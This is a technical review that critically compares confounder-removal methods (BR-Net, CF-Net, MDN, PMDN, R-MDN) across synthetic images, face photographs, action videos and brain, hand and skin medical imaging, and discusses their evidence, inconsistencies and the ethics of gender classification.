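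2. If the prediction were independent of B, the network would label the same share of both halves "group 2", so it would be right on exactly half of these images.
3. On the remaining third, A allows an accuracy of at most 5/6.
4. The overall limit is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 5/6 = 61.1 percent.

Mean independence, the condition in BR-Net's theorem, is weaker, and a similar calculation gives a limit of about 72 percent. BR-Net's score was far above both limits, so if the network was trained as described, its features met neither condition. The suitable target for these images is independence within each group, and MDN includes the label in its regression for this purpose.

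### Five stages with changing cues

The R-MDN paper also tested BR-Net on data that arrive in five stages, with the network trained on each stage in turn. In the first stage, A and B both range from 3 to 5 in group 1 and from 4 to 6 in group 2. Half of each group falls in the overlap, so the unbiased limit is 75 percent.

In one version, B's ranges move apart by 0.25 per stage, so that by the fifth stage they no longer overlap and B identifies the group perfectly. In another, A's ranges move closer together until they coincide, and the unbiased limit falls to 50 percent. The third version combines both changes, so in its last stage a network could be right every time by using B but would have to guess if it used only A.

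After the final stage, the researchers tested each network on all five stages and averaged its distance from the unbiased limits. The table gives the results in percentage points over five runs. The first row gives the distance, calculated from the ranges, for a network that makes the best possible use of both cues.

| Method | B changes | A changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of both cues | 19 | 19 | 30 |
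| Standard | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| MDN, one network per stage | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| BR-Net | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| PMDN | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| R-MDN | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The standard network used B almost as fully as possible. BR-Net and PMDN removed most of the advantage this gave, and R-MDN came slightly closer to the limits. In the first two versions, the differences among these three methods are small compared with the variation between BR-Net's runs (a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points). The MDN row is not directly comparable because MDN trained a separate network for each stage instead of one network throughout.

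R-MDN helped less in a vision transformer. When both cues changed, it reduced the average distance from 11.0 to 6.1 points. On stages the transformer had not yet trained on, the distance was still 18.8 points, down from 30.6.

### Removing or moving the confounder

In a further test, the researchers gradually dimmed the confounding blob in the test images until it disappeared. The standard network's accuracy dropped sharply. BR-Net and PMDN were robust to partial dimming but failed once the blob was gone, while R-MDN's accuracy stayed level. These results come from three runs.

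BR-Net and PMDN therefore still depended on the blob, although they had come within a few points of the unbiased limits on images with the usual range of B. B was never below 2.5 during training, so images without a blob were also new to the networks. A network may ignore the difference between a bright blob and a very bright one but still react when there is no blob. The paper compares the test to using a model at a new hospital, but a new scanner would probably alter an image in some unfamiliar way rather than remove the old scanner's effect.

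R-MDN also had trouble when the confounder moved. In a second set of images, the true cue stayed in two opposite corners while the confounding blob moved from the lower left to the upper right over four stages. At every stage, a classifier using only the true cue could reach at most 75 percent accuracy, while one using both cues could reach 87.5 percent.

After all four stages, R-MDN's accuracy was on average 4.6 points from the unbiased limit, compared with 12.4 for the standard network. But when the researchers tested each network on the next stage before training on it, R-MDN was 23.8 points from the limit and the standard network 25.0. Both must have scored below the limit of 75 percent, because even a network that uses both cues can reach only 87.5 percent. R-MDN therefore scored about 51 percent and the standard network about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

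The paper presents this experiment as further evidence that R-MDN learns features free of the confounder. That may be true of the network after it has trained on every position, but R-MDN barely helped it handle a new position. The result is hard to reconcile with the dimming test, because moving the blob also leaves its old position empty.

### Coloured digits

Kim and colleagues had earlier used coloured digits to test their mutual-information method. They gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own typical colour in the training images, with some random variation, and coloured the test images regardless of the digit. As the variation in the training colours shrank, colour became a more useful shortcut and a standard network lost more test accuracy. Their method prevented much of this loss.

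Shape alone identifies almost every digit, so an unbiased network can score close to 100 percent. A network that relies on colour therefore scores too low on the recoloured test images, whereas one that relies on B scores too high on the blobs. Converting the digit images to grey is an easy remedy because it removes most of the colour information, although differences in brightness remain. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs, using pictures of objects in colour and grey.

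None of the papers on BR-Net, MDN, PMDN and R-MDN used coloured digits. The BR-Net paper left Kim and colleagues' method out of its blob experiment because B is continuous, and compared it with BR-Net only on faces.

### How the blobs differ from real attributes

The blobs make the confounder unusually easy to remove. Its location is known, so covering the lower-left quarter of the original images would remove nearly all of it, whereas skin shade affects a whole face and age affects tissue throughout the brain. The metadata are also exact, because the recorded value of B is the number the program used to draw the blob, while a dermatologist's rating of skin shade or a child's answers about puberty are only estimates.

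B is also a single number that the program draws separately from A within each group, and the two affect different pixels. In the HIV study, ageing and disease can change the same tissue, so a method may have to separate two effects on one measurement. The blob experiments can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, as MDN does with very small batches, but success on them is weak evidence that the method could separate ageing from disease in a brain scan.

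## Results on face photographs and video

Adeli and colleagues also tested BR-Net on face photographs, with gender as the label and skin shade as the attribute, and Lu and colleagues tested MDN on the same set. For the photographs, unlike the blobs, the highest score a network can reach without using skin shade is unknown, so a high score can't show that a network is using shade.

### The Gender Shades photographs

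To test commercial gender classifiers, Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations with mostly light or mostly dark skin. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, with types 1 to 3 counted as "lighter" and 4 to 6 as "darker". The gender labels come from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

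| Country | People | Women | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |

Programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent on darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent on lighter-skinned men.

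The BR-Net and MDN experiments used 1,253 of the photographs, 561 of women and 692 of men. Skin shade barely predicts gender in this set, since women make up 46 percent of the darker group and 43 percent of the lighter one. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, making predictions independent of the darker-lighter division would therefore reduce accuracy very little. But using shade as a shortcut, the way the HIV network used age, would also improve accuracy very little. If a network does worse on darker faces, the cause is probably something else, such as earlier training on other images. Lu and colleagues started from VGG16, a standard image network already trained on the ImageNet photographs, because they expected the imbalance in those photographs to carry over.

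### BR-Net's gains

Adeli and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation five times with VGG16 and five times with a deeper network, ResNet50. Each run divided the photographs into five parts and trained five networks, testing each on a different part after training it on the other four.

| Measure | VGG16, standard | VGG16, BR-Net | ResNet50, standard | ResNet50, BR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 94.1% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 94.1% |
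| Equality-of-opportunity gap (points) | 4.29 | 2.02 | 11.2 | 2.87 |

BR-Net made about 37 percent fewer errors in both cases. If errors had fallen by the same proportion for every shade, the gaps would have shrunk to about 2.7 and 7.1 points. The gaps shrank further, especially with ResNet50, so BR-Net seems to have helped most on the shades where the standard network was least accurate.

BR-Net's higher accuracy is not evidence that it removed shade from the features. With ResNet50, a network trained to predict both shade and gender reached 94.0 percent, almost the same as BR-Net, even though its training favors features that retain shade. A simple correlation penalty reached 94.2 percent. Almost any additional objective may help a network trained on only about 1,000 photographs.

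The narrower gaps are better evidence, but they come from small groups. The set averages 94 women and 115 men per shade, so one photograph changes a group's true positive rate by about a point. Even if a classifier's true rate were 95 percent for every shade, groups of this size would show differences of about 2.5 points between two shades by chance. BR-Net's remaining gaps are therefore about as small as this set can measure. The standard VGG16 network's gap of 4.29 is not far above that level, but chance can't plausibly explain ResNet50's gap of 11.2.

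Kim and colleagues' mutual-information method removed more information about shade than BR-Net did. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* reports a dcor² of 0.18 between shade and the method's features, against 0.23 for BR-Net. BR-Net may have removed less because it aims only for mean independence. Adeli and colleagues calculated dcor² on the whole set of faces after training the networks on it, so features of new faces could depend more strongly on shade.

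### MDN's gains by shade

Lu and colleagues also ran five-fold cross-validation five times, using VGG16 and a batch size of 250. The table gives balanced accuracy for each skin type (in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals) and dcor² between features and shade.

| Skin type | Standard | Batch normalisation | MDN-FC | MDN-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 95.2 ± 1.5 | 96.6 ± 0.6 | 95.9 ± 1.2 | 96.2 ± 1.1 |
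| 2 | 94.5 ± 0.8 | 95.7 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.2 ± 0.6 |
| 3 | 94.9 ± 1.2 | 95.2 ± 1.1 | 94.5 ± 1.7 | 96.4 ± 0.8 |
| 4 | 95.0 ± 1.6 | 94.9 ± 1.4 | 94.3 ± 1.8 | 95.7 ± 1.6 |
| 5 | 93.3 ± 0.8 | 93.8 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.8 | 95.1 ± 0.7 |
| 6 (darkest) | 87.6 ± 1.4 | 88.5 ± 1.0 | 90.9 ± 1.0 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| Average | 93.4 ± 0.7 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.4 |
| dcor², women | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
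| dcor², men | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

MDN-Conv has the best average, but much of its gain looks like general improvement, because its errors fell by 27 percent on the darkest faces and by 25 percent on the other five types together. MDN-FC, which corrects only one layer, is more informative because it gained 3.3 points on the darkest faces and an average of only 0.3 across the other types. Batch normalisation gained 0.9 points on the darkest faces, so standardising the features doesn't account for all of MDN-FC's gain there.

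An MDN network has an advantage over the others in this comparison because it also receives the dermatologist's rating of each test face. Subtracting a multiple of that rating can work like a different decision threshold for each skin type. Lu and colleagues don't report testing the standard network with a separate threshold for each type, which would have shown whether this effect alone explains the gain on the darkest faces. They also didn't compare MDN with BR-Net or any other debiasing method on these photographs.

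With MDN-Conv, the features became less dependent on shade for women but more dependent for men, whose dcor² rose from 0.05 ± 0.01 to 0.08 ± 0.01, more than the variation between runs would explain. Lu and colleagues emphasise that the values for men and women ended up close together, and interpret this as the correction treating both genders alike. A less favourable explanation is that MDN's single shade coefficient corrected too little for women and too much for men, which would also bring the two values together.

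Some of the remaining dependence may be due to chance. Recomputing dcor² with shuffled shade labels would show how much, but Lu and colleagues don't report this. Their values also can't be compared directly with BR-Net's 0.23, because Lu and colleagues measured dependence within each gender and BR-Net's figure covers both together.

### Shade, country and camera

The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about how the networks would perform on other people. All five runs use the same 1,253 photographs, so the intervals reflect random differences in training and in how the set was divided, not the choice of people. Even these intervals overlap for MDN-Conv and the standard network on three of the six skin types. If the darkest type has about the average number of photographs, 209, the gain from 87.6 to 91.0 percent amounts to about seven faces. In a group of that size, an accuracy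 of 90 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The difference between two networks tested on the same faces is more certain than that, but it still depends on a few people.

Shade is also closely tied to where the photograph comes from. Guessing "darker" for every African parliamentarian and "lighter" for every European would be right for 91 percent of the original set. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the European portraits tend to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, that the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal vary more in lighting, and that the Swedish portraits have a shadow on the face. Cropping to the face, as Lu and colleagues did, removes the background but not these differences. A network could therefore infer shade from them, and a method that appears to remove shade might actually be making the network less sensitive to lighting or pose.

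To test whether picture quality explained the disparity, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated their audit on the South African portraits, which have consistent lighting and include both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women and nobody else. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, but given this result, picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole disparity. Lu and colleagues don't report results by country, so it isn't clear whether MDN's gains would hold within South Africa.

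Skin colour may not be the cause, even if picture quality is ruled out. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) attributes to Buolamwini and Gebru the conjecture that accuracy would change with gender and skin colour if everything else stayed the same. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious in their own paper. They suggested that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data.

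*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested skin colour more directly, using a close copy of the set with parliamentarians from the same six countries. According to the summary in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), the study changed only the skin type in each picture and found that this had very little effect on an open-source gender classifier. The result covers one classifier and artificially altered pictures. If it holds more widely, the shade label is mainly a stand-in for other differences between the groups. BR-Net would then discourage the extractor from using anything that predicts shade, including face shape. This might help darker women, or it might discard information the classifier needs.

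Testing on an outside dataset would help to separate these explanations. One such dataset, Transects, consists of computer-generated faces balanced for attributes such as hair length and skin colour. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) trained gender classifiers on photographs of celebrities and tested them on Transects, where its method reduced bias more than the alternatives. The published BR-Net and MDN scores come entirely from cross-validation within the parliamentarians' photographs, so the test faces come from the same source as the training faces.

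### Newer work on larger face collections

Recent work on fairness in face classification often uses larger collections. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. UTKFace has about 20,000 faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and FairFace has more than 100,000 labelled by age, gender and race. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses all three to compare existing methods.

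These collections allow a harder test than Gender Shades because a network can use gender or age as a shortcut during training, and the experiment can show whether a method prevents this. *SHaSaM* (2026), which selects difficult training examples using attribute labels, chooses the CelebA labels that correlate most strongly with being male or young, except extreme cases such as heavy makeup. It also varies the amount of bias in training.

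Several of the newer methods tested on CelebA and UTKFace have no adversarial head. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise inside a vision transformer. Its baselines include contrastive learning, masks on the transformer's attention, and small trainable modules added to a fixed network.

Adversarial heads are still used for other tasks on faces. *FairViT-GAN* (2025) predicts how attractive people will find a face, using gradient reversal against a head that predicts the protected attribute. Reversal alone can't ensure that the extractor becomes invariant to the attribute, although the paper describes it as doing so. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) applies gradient reversal to face recognition. Earlier systems used it mainly to suppress age, so that a person's features would stay the same over the years, and the paper extends it to several groups of facial attributes. Neither design uses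 BR-Net's squared correlation.

BR-Net and MDN are hard to use on large collections because they need attribute labels. Few projects can have a dermatologist rate every face, and Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, point out that some countries prohibit disclosing attributes such as gender or race. Their method uses other labels, such as whether someone has a big nose. It finds the labels on which a standard network's accuracy is most uneven, then trains the network to keep each combination of those labels and the target label in a separate cluster. This helps with gender or age only if the chosen labels correlate with them, which nobody can check without gender or age labels.

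### The objection to classifying gender

Some researchers object to gender classification itself. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) argues that programs with only two gender categories harm non-binary people, and that transgender people also risk being misgendered. It links misgendering to depression and lower self-worth, and notes that people can't correct a program's mistake as they could another person's. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes user feedback as a remedy.

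Buolamwini and Gebru accept that two labels are a reductive view of gender. They used two labels because the programs they were auditing did, and an audit has to measure the product as sold. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) defends training a gender classifier if it is used only to study how gender bias gets into image collections. The paper opposes automated gender recognition in practice and concedes that its own classifier still lends legitimacy to a binary view of gender, whatever the researchers call it.

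Neither defence fits BR-Net or MDN very well, because their experiments were meant to produce a better gender classifier, not to audit one or study a dataset. They are easier to defend as tests of a general method on photographs with careful skin ratings. Researchers could use the same ratings with a less contentious label, such as whether the person is smiling, if someone added it to the photographs. The objection doesn't invalidate the measured differences between methods, but it limits what the accuracy figures mean. A score of 96 percent measures agreement with labels based on names, titles and appearance, so it doesn't show how well the classifier works for people whom those labels misdescribe.

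### Scenes in action videos

Lu and colleagues also applied MDN to recognising actions in video, a task without this problem. Videos of the same action often share a setting, so a network can recognise the setting instead of the movement. The Holistic Video Understanding (HVU) dataset has 572,000 clips, with labels for 882 actions and 282 scenes. Lu and colleagues trained on 481,000 clips and measured accuracy on 31,000 others, using the 50 most common scenes as metadata.

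The score was mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks clips of an action above other clips, averaged over all the actions.

| Network | dcor² with scene | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with batch normalisation | 0.335 | 39.7% |
| Same network without normalisation | 0.307 | 42.4% |
| Without normalisation, plus MDN-FC | 0.182 | 40.3% |

Adding MDN reduced dcor² by about two fifths and lowered precision by 2.1 points. MDN did better on both measures than the usual form of the network, which includes batch normalisation, but its 0.6-point lead in precision may be due to chance, as the paper gives no confidence intervals. The plotted dcor² comes from the training clips. The layer had no columns for the other 232 scenes, so it couldn't correct for them.

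The scene is a more difficult attribute than skin shade because it involves task bias. Swimming, for example, usually takes place in water. Lu and colleagues give two explanations for the lower precision: MDN may have stopped the network from using the scene as a shortcut, or it may have removed features that help to recognise the action. Testing on the validation clips can't show which is right, because they come from the same dataset and presumably pair actions with their usual scenes. Testing on clips of familiar actions in unusual places could, because losing the shortcut shouldn't lower the score there, but losing useful features would.

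## Results on medical images with a known confounder

In most of the medical studies, unlike in the face photographs, the confounder helps predict the label in the training data. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the two CF-Net studies in which Zhao and colleagues also tested the networks on people matched on the confounder, so that relying on it no longer helped.

### HIV and age

For each of the 122 patients in the HIV study, Zhao and colleagues selected the control closest in age, then scored the networks on this subset without retraining them. The patients had a mean age of 50.6 and the selected controls 50.1.

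| Measure | Standard network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, full cohort | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger patients detected | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Older patients detected | 65.7% | 76.4% |

CF-Net's lead is statistically significant on the matched subset (p = 0.035) but not on the full cohort (p = 0.068). The standard network scored 3.2 points lower on the matched subset, where age is not a useful cue, than on the full cohort, while CF-Net's score did not drop. This would be expected if CF-Net ignored age and the standard network did not. The gap in detection between older and younger patients also fell, from 29 to 14 points.

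However, some of these figures are inconsistent. The full cohort and the matched subset contain the same 122 patients, so each network should detect the same share of patients in both. CF-Net detects 75.4 percent in both, but the standard network detects 59.8 percent in the full cohort and 52.5 percent in the subset. If 59.8 percent is right, the standard network's balanced accuracy on the subset would be about 72 percent, and CF-Net's lead would be about two points instead of six. CF-Net's precision, the share of the people it labels as patients who are patients, is also inconsistent. It is 73.0 percent for the whole subset but 76.7 percent for its younger members and 88.1 percent for its older ones, and the overall figure should lie between the other two. The article doesn't explain either discrepancy, but the columns may come from different training runs.

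The matching is also incomplete because it equalised the groups' average ages but not their spread. The standard deviation is 11.5 years for controls and 8.4 for patients, so a very young or very old person is still more likely to be a control. This difference could help a network that uses age, so it probably doesn't explain CF-Net's lead.

*Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* reports more comparisons on the same scans, but only for the full cohort. The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control. The dcor² values measure the dependence between features and age among controls.

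| Network | Balanced accuracy | AUC | dcor² with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 80.8% | 0.21 |
| Also trained to predict age | 74.2% | 82.5% | 0.47 |
| Adversarial head with squared error | 64.8% | 75.2% | 0.22 |
| Penalty on correlation between age and output | 73.2% | 80.8% | 0.15 |
| BR-Net | 74.2% | 80.9% | 0.05 |

The network that also learned to predict age had the same balanced accuracy as BR-Net and a higher AUC, although its features depended on age more than any other network's. Accuracy on a cohort where age helps classification therefore can't show whether a network has stopped using age. Nobody has reported this network's score on the matched subset, where it should do worse than BR-Net.

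The AUC column also suggests a simpler explanation for part of BR-Net's gain. BR-Net and the standard network were almost equally good at ranking patients above controls in the full cohort. The standard network's balanced accuracy was lower because it classified too few people as patients at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Lowering its cut-off might have closed most of the gap. The AUC on the matched subset would show whether BR-Net ranks people better when age no longer helps, but neither paper reports it.

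Squared error did badly here, as expected from the argument about ill-posed objectives. It lowered balanced accuracy by seven points and left the dependence on age unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues also mapped which parts of the brain most influenced each network. The standard network relied on areas near the ventricles and cerebellum, which change markedly with age. CF-Net relied more on the precentral and postcentral gyri, which other studies have linked to HIV. The maps are consistent with the claim that CF-Net learned signs of disease, and so is the finding that a new age predictor performed almost at random on its features. But many brain regions have some published link to HIV, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves.

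### Sex and puberty in adolescents

The second CF-Net study classified sex from scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was pubertal development, scored from the participants' own answers. The average score was 3.41 for girls and 2.86 for boys, although the two groups had similar ages. The matched subset had 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of scores. Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of CF-Net that differed only in whose scans they used to train the adversarial head. The table gives balanced accuracy.

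| Network | Full cohort | Matched subset | Early puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| CF-Net, head trained on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| CF-Net, head trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| CF-Net, head trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

The standard network had the best score on the full cohort but lost three points on the matched subset. CF-Net with its head trained on boys lost only 0.3 points. It led the standard network by 1.2 points on that subset, a difference the paper doesn't mark as significant. Most of its benefit was in early puberty (p = 0.039), where the standard network mistook many girls for boys. In that group, the standard network correctly identified 68.1 percent of girls and CF-Net 87.0 percent.

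The other two versions did worse than the standard network in every column. The version with the head trained on everyone scored four points lower on the matched subset. Relying on puberty brings no advantage there, so the drop can't come from giving up that shortcut. The network must have lost information about sex itself, which is expected in theory when a method enforces full independence. This result is some of the best experimental support for training the head on only one class.

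It also shows how much the results depend on the choice of class. Training on boys may have worked better because there were few girls with low scores, but Zhao and colleagues compared all three versions on the same test scans, so the best version's score may be partly due to luck. Anyone using CF-Net on a new problem would need a separate matched validation set to choose the class, and a small study may not have enough people for one.

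### Bone age and sex

The third study estimated bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, with 3,153 held out for testing. The boys averaged 135 months old and the girls 119. The standard network had an average error of 13.8 months and tended to predict higher ages for girls than for boys with the same recorded bone age, especially between 110 and 200 months. CF-Net reduced this gap and lowered the average error to 11.2 months.

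For this result, the adversarial head was trained on the resampled set, in which sex and bone age were unrelated. Training it on all the children instead gave about the same error as the standard network, so the improvement doesn't come from adding an adversarial head alone.

The bone-age experiment had no matched test set, so the best evidence that CF-Net reduced the bias is the smaller gap between boys and girls of the same bone age. But it may be wrong for the network to ignore sex. If a girl's hand looks more mature than that of a boy with the same recorded bone age, knowing the child's sex would help correct the estimate. An obvious alternative is to give the network the child's sex, which a clinic would normally know, but the article reports no comparison with this approach.

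### Scans pooled from three sites

Lu and colleagues tested MDN on a task where the confounder was the source of the scan. The task was to classify people at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) into four groups: healthy controls, people with HIV, people with mild cognitive impairment, and people with HIV-associated neurocognitive disorder (HAND), who have both HIV and cognitive impairment. UCSF had only 37 people in the HIV group, so Lu and colleagues added training scans from two other sources. SRI International, a research institute, supplied 75 controls and 75 people with HIV. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) supplied 229 controls and 397 people with cognitive impairment, but nobody with HIV. A network could therefore learn to rule out HIV whenever a scan looked like it came from ADNI.

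They scored the networks only on UCSF participants, who all came from the same source, so recognising the source could not help the networks tell the groups apart. The table gives the share of each group that the networks classified correctly.

| Group at UCSF | No added normalisation | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 8.3% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 41.7% |
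| HIV | 63.0% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 32.4% |
| Cognitive impairment | 37.8% | 54.6% | 51.4% | 73.7% |
| HAND | 42.1% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| Average | 37.8% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| dcor² with source | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

MDN clearly reduced the dependence on the source, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. Its average is 1.4 points above that of group normalisation, a standard layer that, like batch normalisation, ignores metadata. The HIV group has only 37 people, so classifying two more of them correctly would raise the average by the same amount. Training also continued until accuracy on the test scans levelled off, which can inflate all the scores.

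The networks differed more in which people they misclassified. MDN recognised far more controls and people with cognitive impairment, but only about half as many people with HIV. Lu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy became more even across the groups, with the standard deviation falling from at least 22.5 points to 18.1. But missing two thirds of the HIV group, as MDN did, might be worse for a clinic than wrongly flagging healthy people.

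Part of this shift may amount to moving the boundaries between the four diagnoses. The only metadata in this experiment was the source, which was the same for every person in the test, so each MDN layer subtracted the same amounts from everyone's features. That has much the same effect as moving those boundaries. MDN also changed what the network learned during training, and the results don't separate the two effects.

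Vento and colleagues used the same three sources to compare PMDN with MDN and an adversarial network. They added age and sex to the metadata and tested on people from all three sources instead of UCSF alone. The table shows the range of results over four batch sizes, from 20 to 240. Accuracy is the average over the four groups, so giving everyone the same diagnosis would score 25 percent.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of output with age | dcor² of output with source |
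|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.5–49.7% | 0.43–0.49 | 0.39–0.46 |
| Adversarial | 25.8–27.8% | 0.38–0.54 | 0.09–0.17 |
| MDN | 41.2–46.2% | 0.19–0.24 | 0.13–0.16 |
| PMDN | 50.7–51.9% | 0.18–0.21 | 0.15–0.17 |

The adversarial network, which used the same correlation loss as CF-Net, did little better than giving everyone the same diagnosis, and its output still depended on age. Vento and colleagues attribute this to the number of confounders. Another possible reason is that diagnosis and source are closely linked in these data, and the paper doesn't mention training the head on only one group, which CF-Net does. The result is a reason for caution about adversarial training with several confounders, but it may not be a fair test of CF-Net.

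PMDN's higher accuracy isn't good evidence that it removed the confounding either, because a model can score well on this test set by using the source of the scan. A program that ignored the brain and labelled every ADNI scan as cognitive impairment, every SRI scan as HIV and every UCSF scan as HAND would be right for 73 percent of the people with cognitive impairment, 67 percent of the HIV group, everyone with HAND and no controls, an average of 60 percent across the four groups. No method in the table reached that score. The lower correlations are better evidence for PMDN, although they show no advantage over MDN for the source. Testing at UCSF alone, as the earlier study did, would have been more informative.

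### R-MDN on three larger datasets

*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* also examined sex and puberty, using a much larger dataset of 10,686 scans of children aged about ten from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. Girls again had higher puberty scores than boys, 2.18 against 1.37. The batch size was 128, the largest that fitted in the graphics card's memory.

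| Method | Accuracy | dcor² with puberty, boys | dcor² with puberty, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| BR-Net | 81.6% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MDN | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| PMDN | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| R-MDN | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The features depended more on puberty with MDN than with no correction. MDN had also increased dependence on the confounder in the blob images when each batch held two images. Here, each batch held only about 1.5 percent of the training scans.

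BR-Net lost five points of accuracy and did not change the dependence among boys. PMDN and R-MDN both reduced the dependence, but the standard network's dcor² was only about 0.02, so there was little to remove. R-MDN's reduction for boys, from 0.013 to 0.010, is about as large as the variation between test folds.

The paper favours R-MDN over PMDN because R-MDN was equally accurate for both sexes, while PMDN recognised girls 4.3 points more often than boys. But a network can be equally accurate for both sexes and still misclassify the least developed girls, which was the problem in the earlier study of adolescents. With more than 10,000 children, it would have been easy to match boys and girls on puberty or to report accuracy at each stage of development. The paper does neither, so the largest of these datasets provides weaker evidence about confounding than the HIV study.

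The second dataset, HAM10000, contains 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. Age is the confounder because some diagnoses are more common in older people and skin changes with age. The researchers divided the images into five stages, with mostly young patients in the first and mostly old ones in the last, and trained each network on one stage after another.

After the last stage, the standard vision transformer had an average accuracy of 71.0 percent and a squared distance correlation (dcor²) with age of 0.086. R-MDN, in its best position near the output, had an accuracy of 69.2 percent and a dcor² of 0.048. BR-Net was more accurate than both, at 72.5 percent, with a dcor² of 0.054. PMDN made the dependence on age three times as strong as in the standard network.

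Two methods that do not use the patients' ages did about as well as R-MDN. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each stage, had a dcor² of 0.047. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs, had a dcor² of 0.051 and an accuracy of 73.6 percent. Both methods are designed only to stop a network from forgetting what it learned in earlier stages, so the lower dependence on age may come from more stable learning rather than from the use of age labels. Adding R-MDN to Learning without Forgetting lowered dcor² to 0.035, but all these differences are small compared with the variation between stages.

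R-MDN also performed worse than the standard network on stages it had not yet been trained on. It scored 0.40 on this measure, called *forward transfer*, compared with 0.51 for the standard network and 0.56 for BR-Net. The R-MDN paper instead emphasises that R-MDN's accuracy on earlier stages improved as training went on. Forward transfer would matter more to a hospital whose patients are getting older.

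The third dataset has 3,880 ADNI scans from 573 people, and the network had to classify each person as healthy, cognitively impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Age and sex were the confounders, and the stages were the years of the scans. R-MDN reduced dcor² from 0.20 to 0.05 in the healthy group, from 0.20 to 0.08 in the cognitively impaired group and from 0.25 to 0.09 in the Alzheimer's group. PMDN did as well in the first two groups but hardly changed dcor² in the third.

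On ADNI, the standard network and PMDN were slightly more accurate on average, which the researchers attribute to the models' use of age and sex. They report that R-MDN did better on later years it had not yet trained on, the reverse of the result on skin lesions. But people in ADNI return for repeated scans, so some people scanned in the later years may already have been in the training data. The researchers didn't test BR-Net on ADNI because the dataset has two confounders.

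### One laboratory and changing rankings

These studies, like the blob experiments, come from overlapping teams at Stanford and SRI. Outsiders can't repeat the HIV study because its scans aren't public. The code is available, as are most of the other scans, at least by application.

In each of these papers, the newest method outperforms the older ones. BR-Net had the best combination of accuracy and independence on the HIV data in 2021, but its close relative was near chance in the 2022 comparison, and BR-Net was the least accurate method on ABCD in 2025. MDN did best on the pooled scans in 2021, but in 2025 it left more dependence than no correction did. This pattern could reflect real progress, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The datasets and batch sizes also differ, so the papers don't establish a stable ranking.

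The negative results are more convincing than the rankings, because the laboratory had no reason to want MDN to fail with moderate batch sizes or CF-Net to fail when its head was trained on the wrong group.

### Uses by other groups

The most substantial independent study is *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (2021). Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, with the scanner as the unwanted attribute. They used the uniform-confusion loss of Alvi and colleagues rather than BR-Net's correlation loss. The scans came from UK Biobank (5,508 for training), OASIS (813) and Whitehall II (452).

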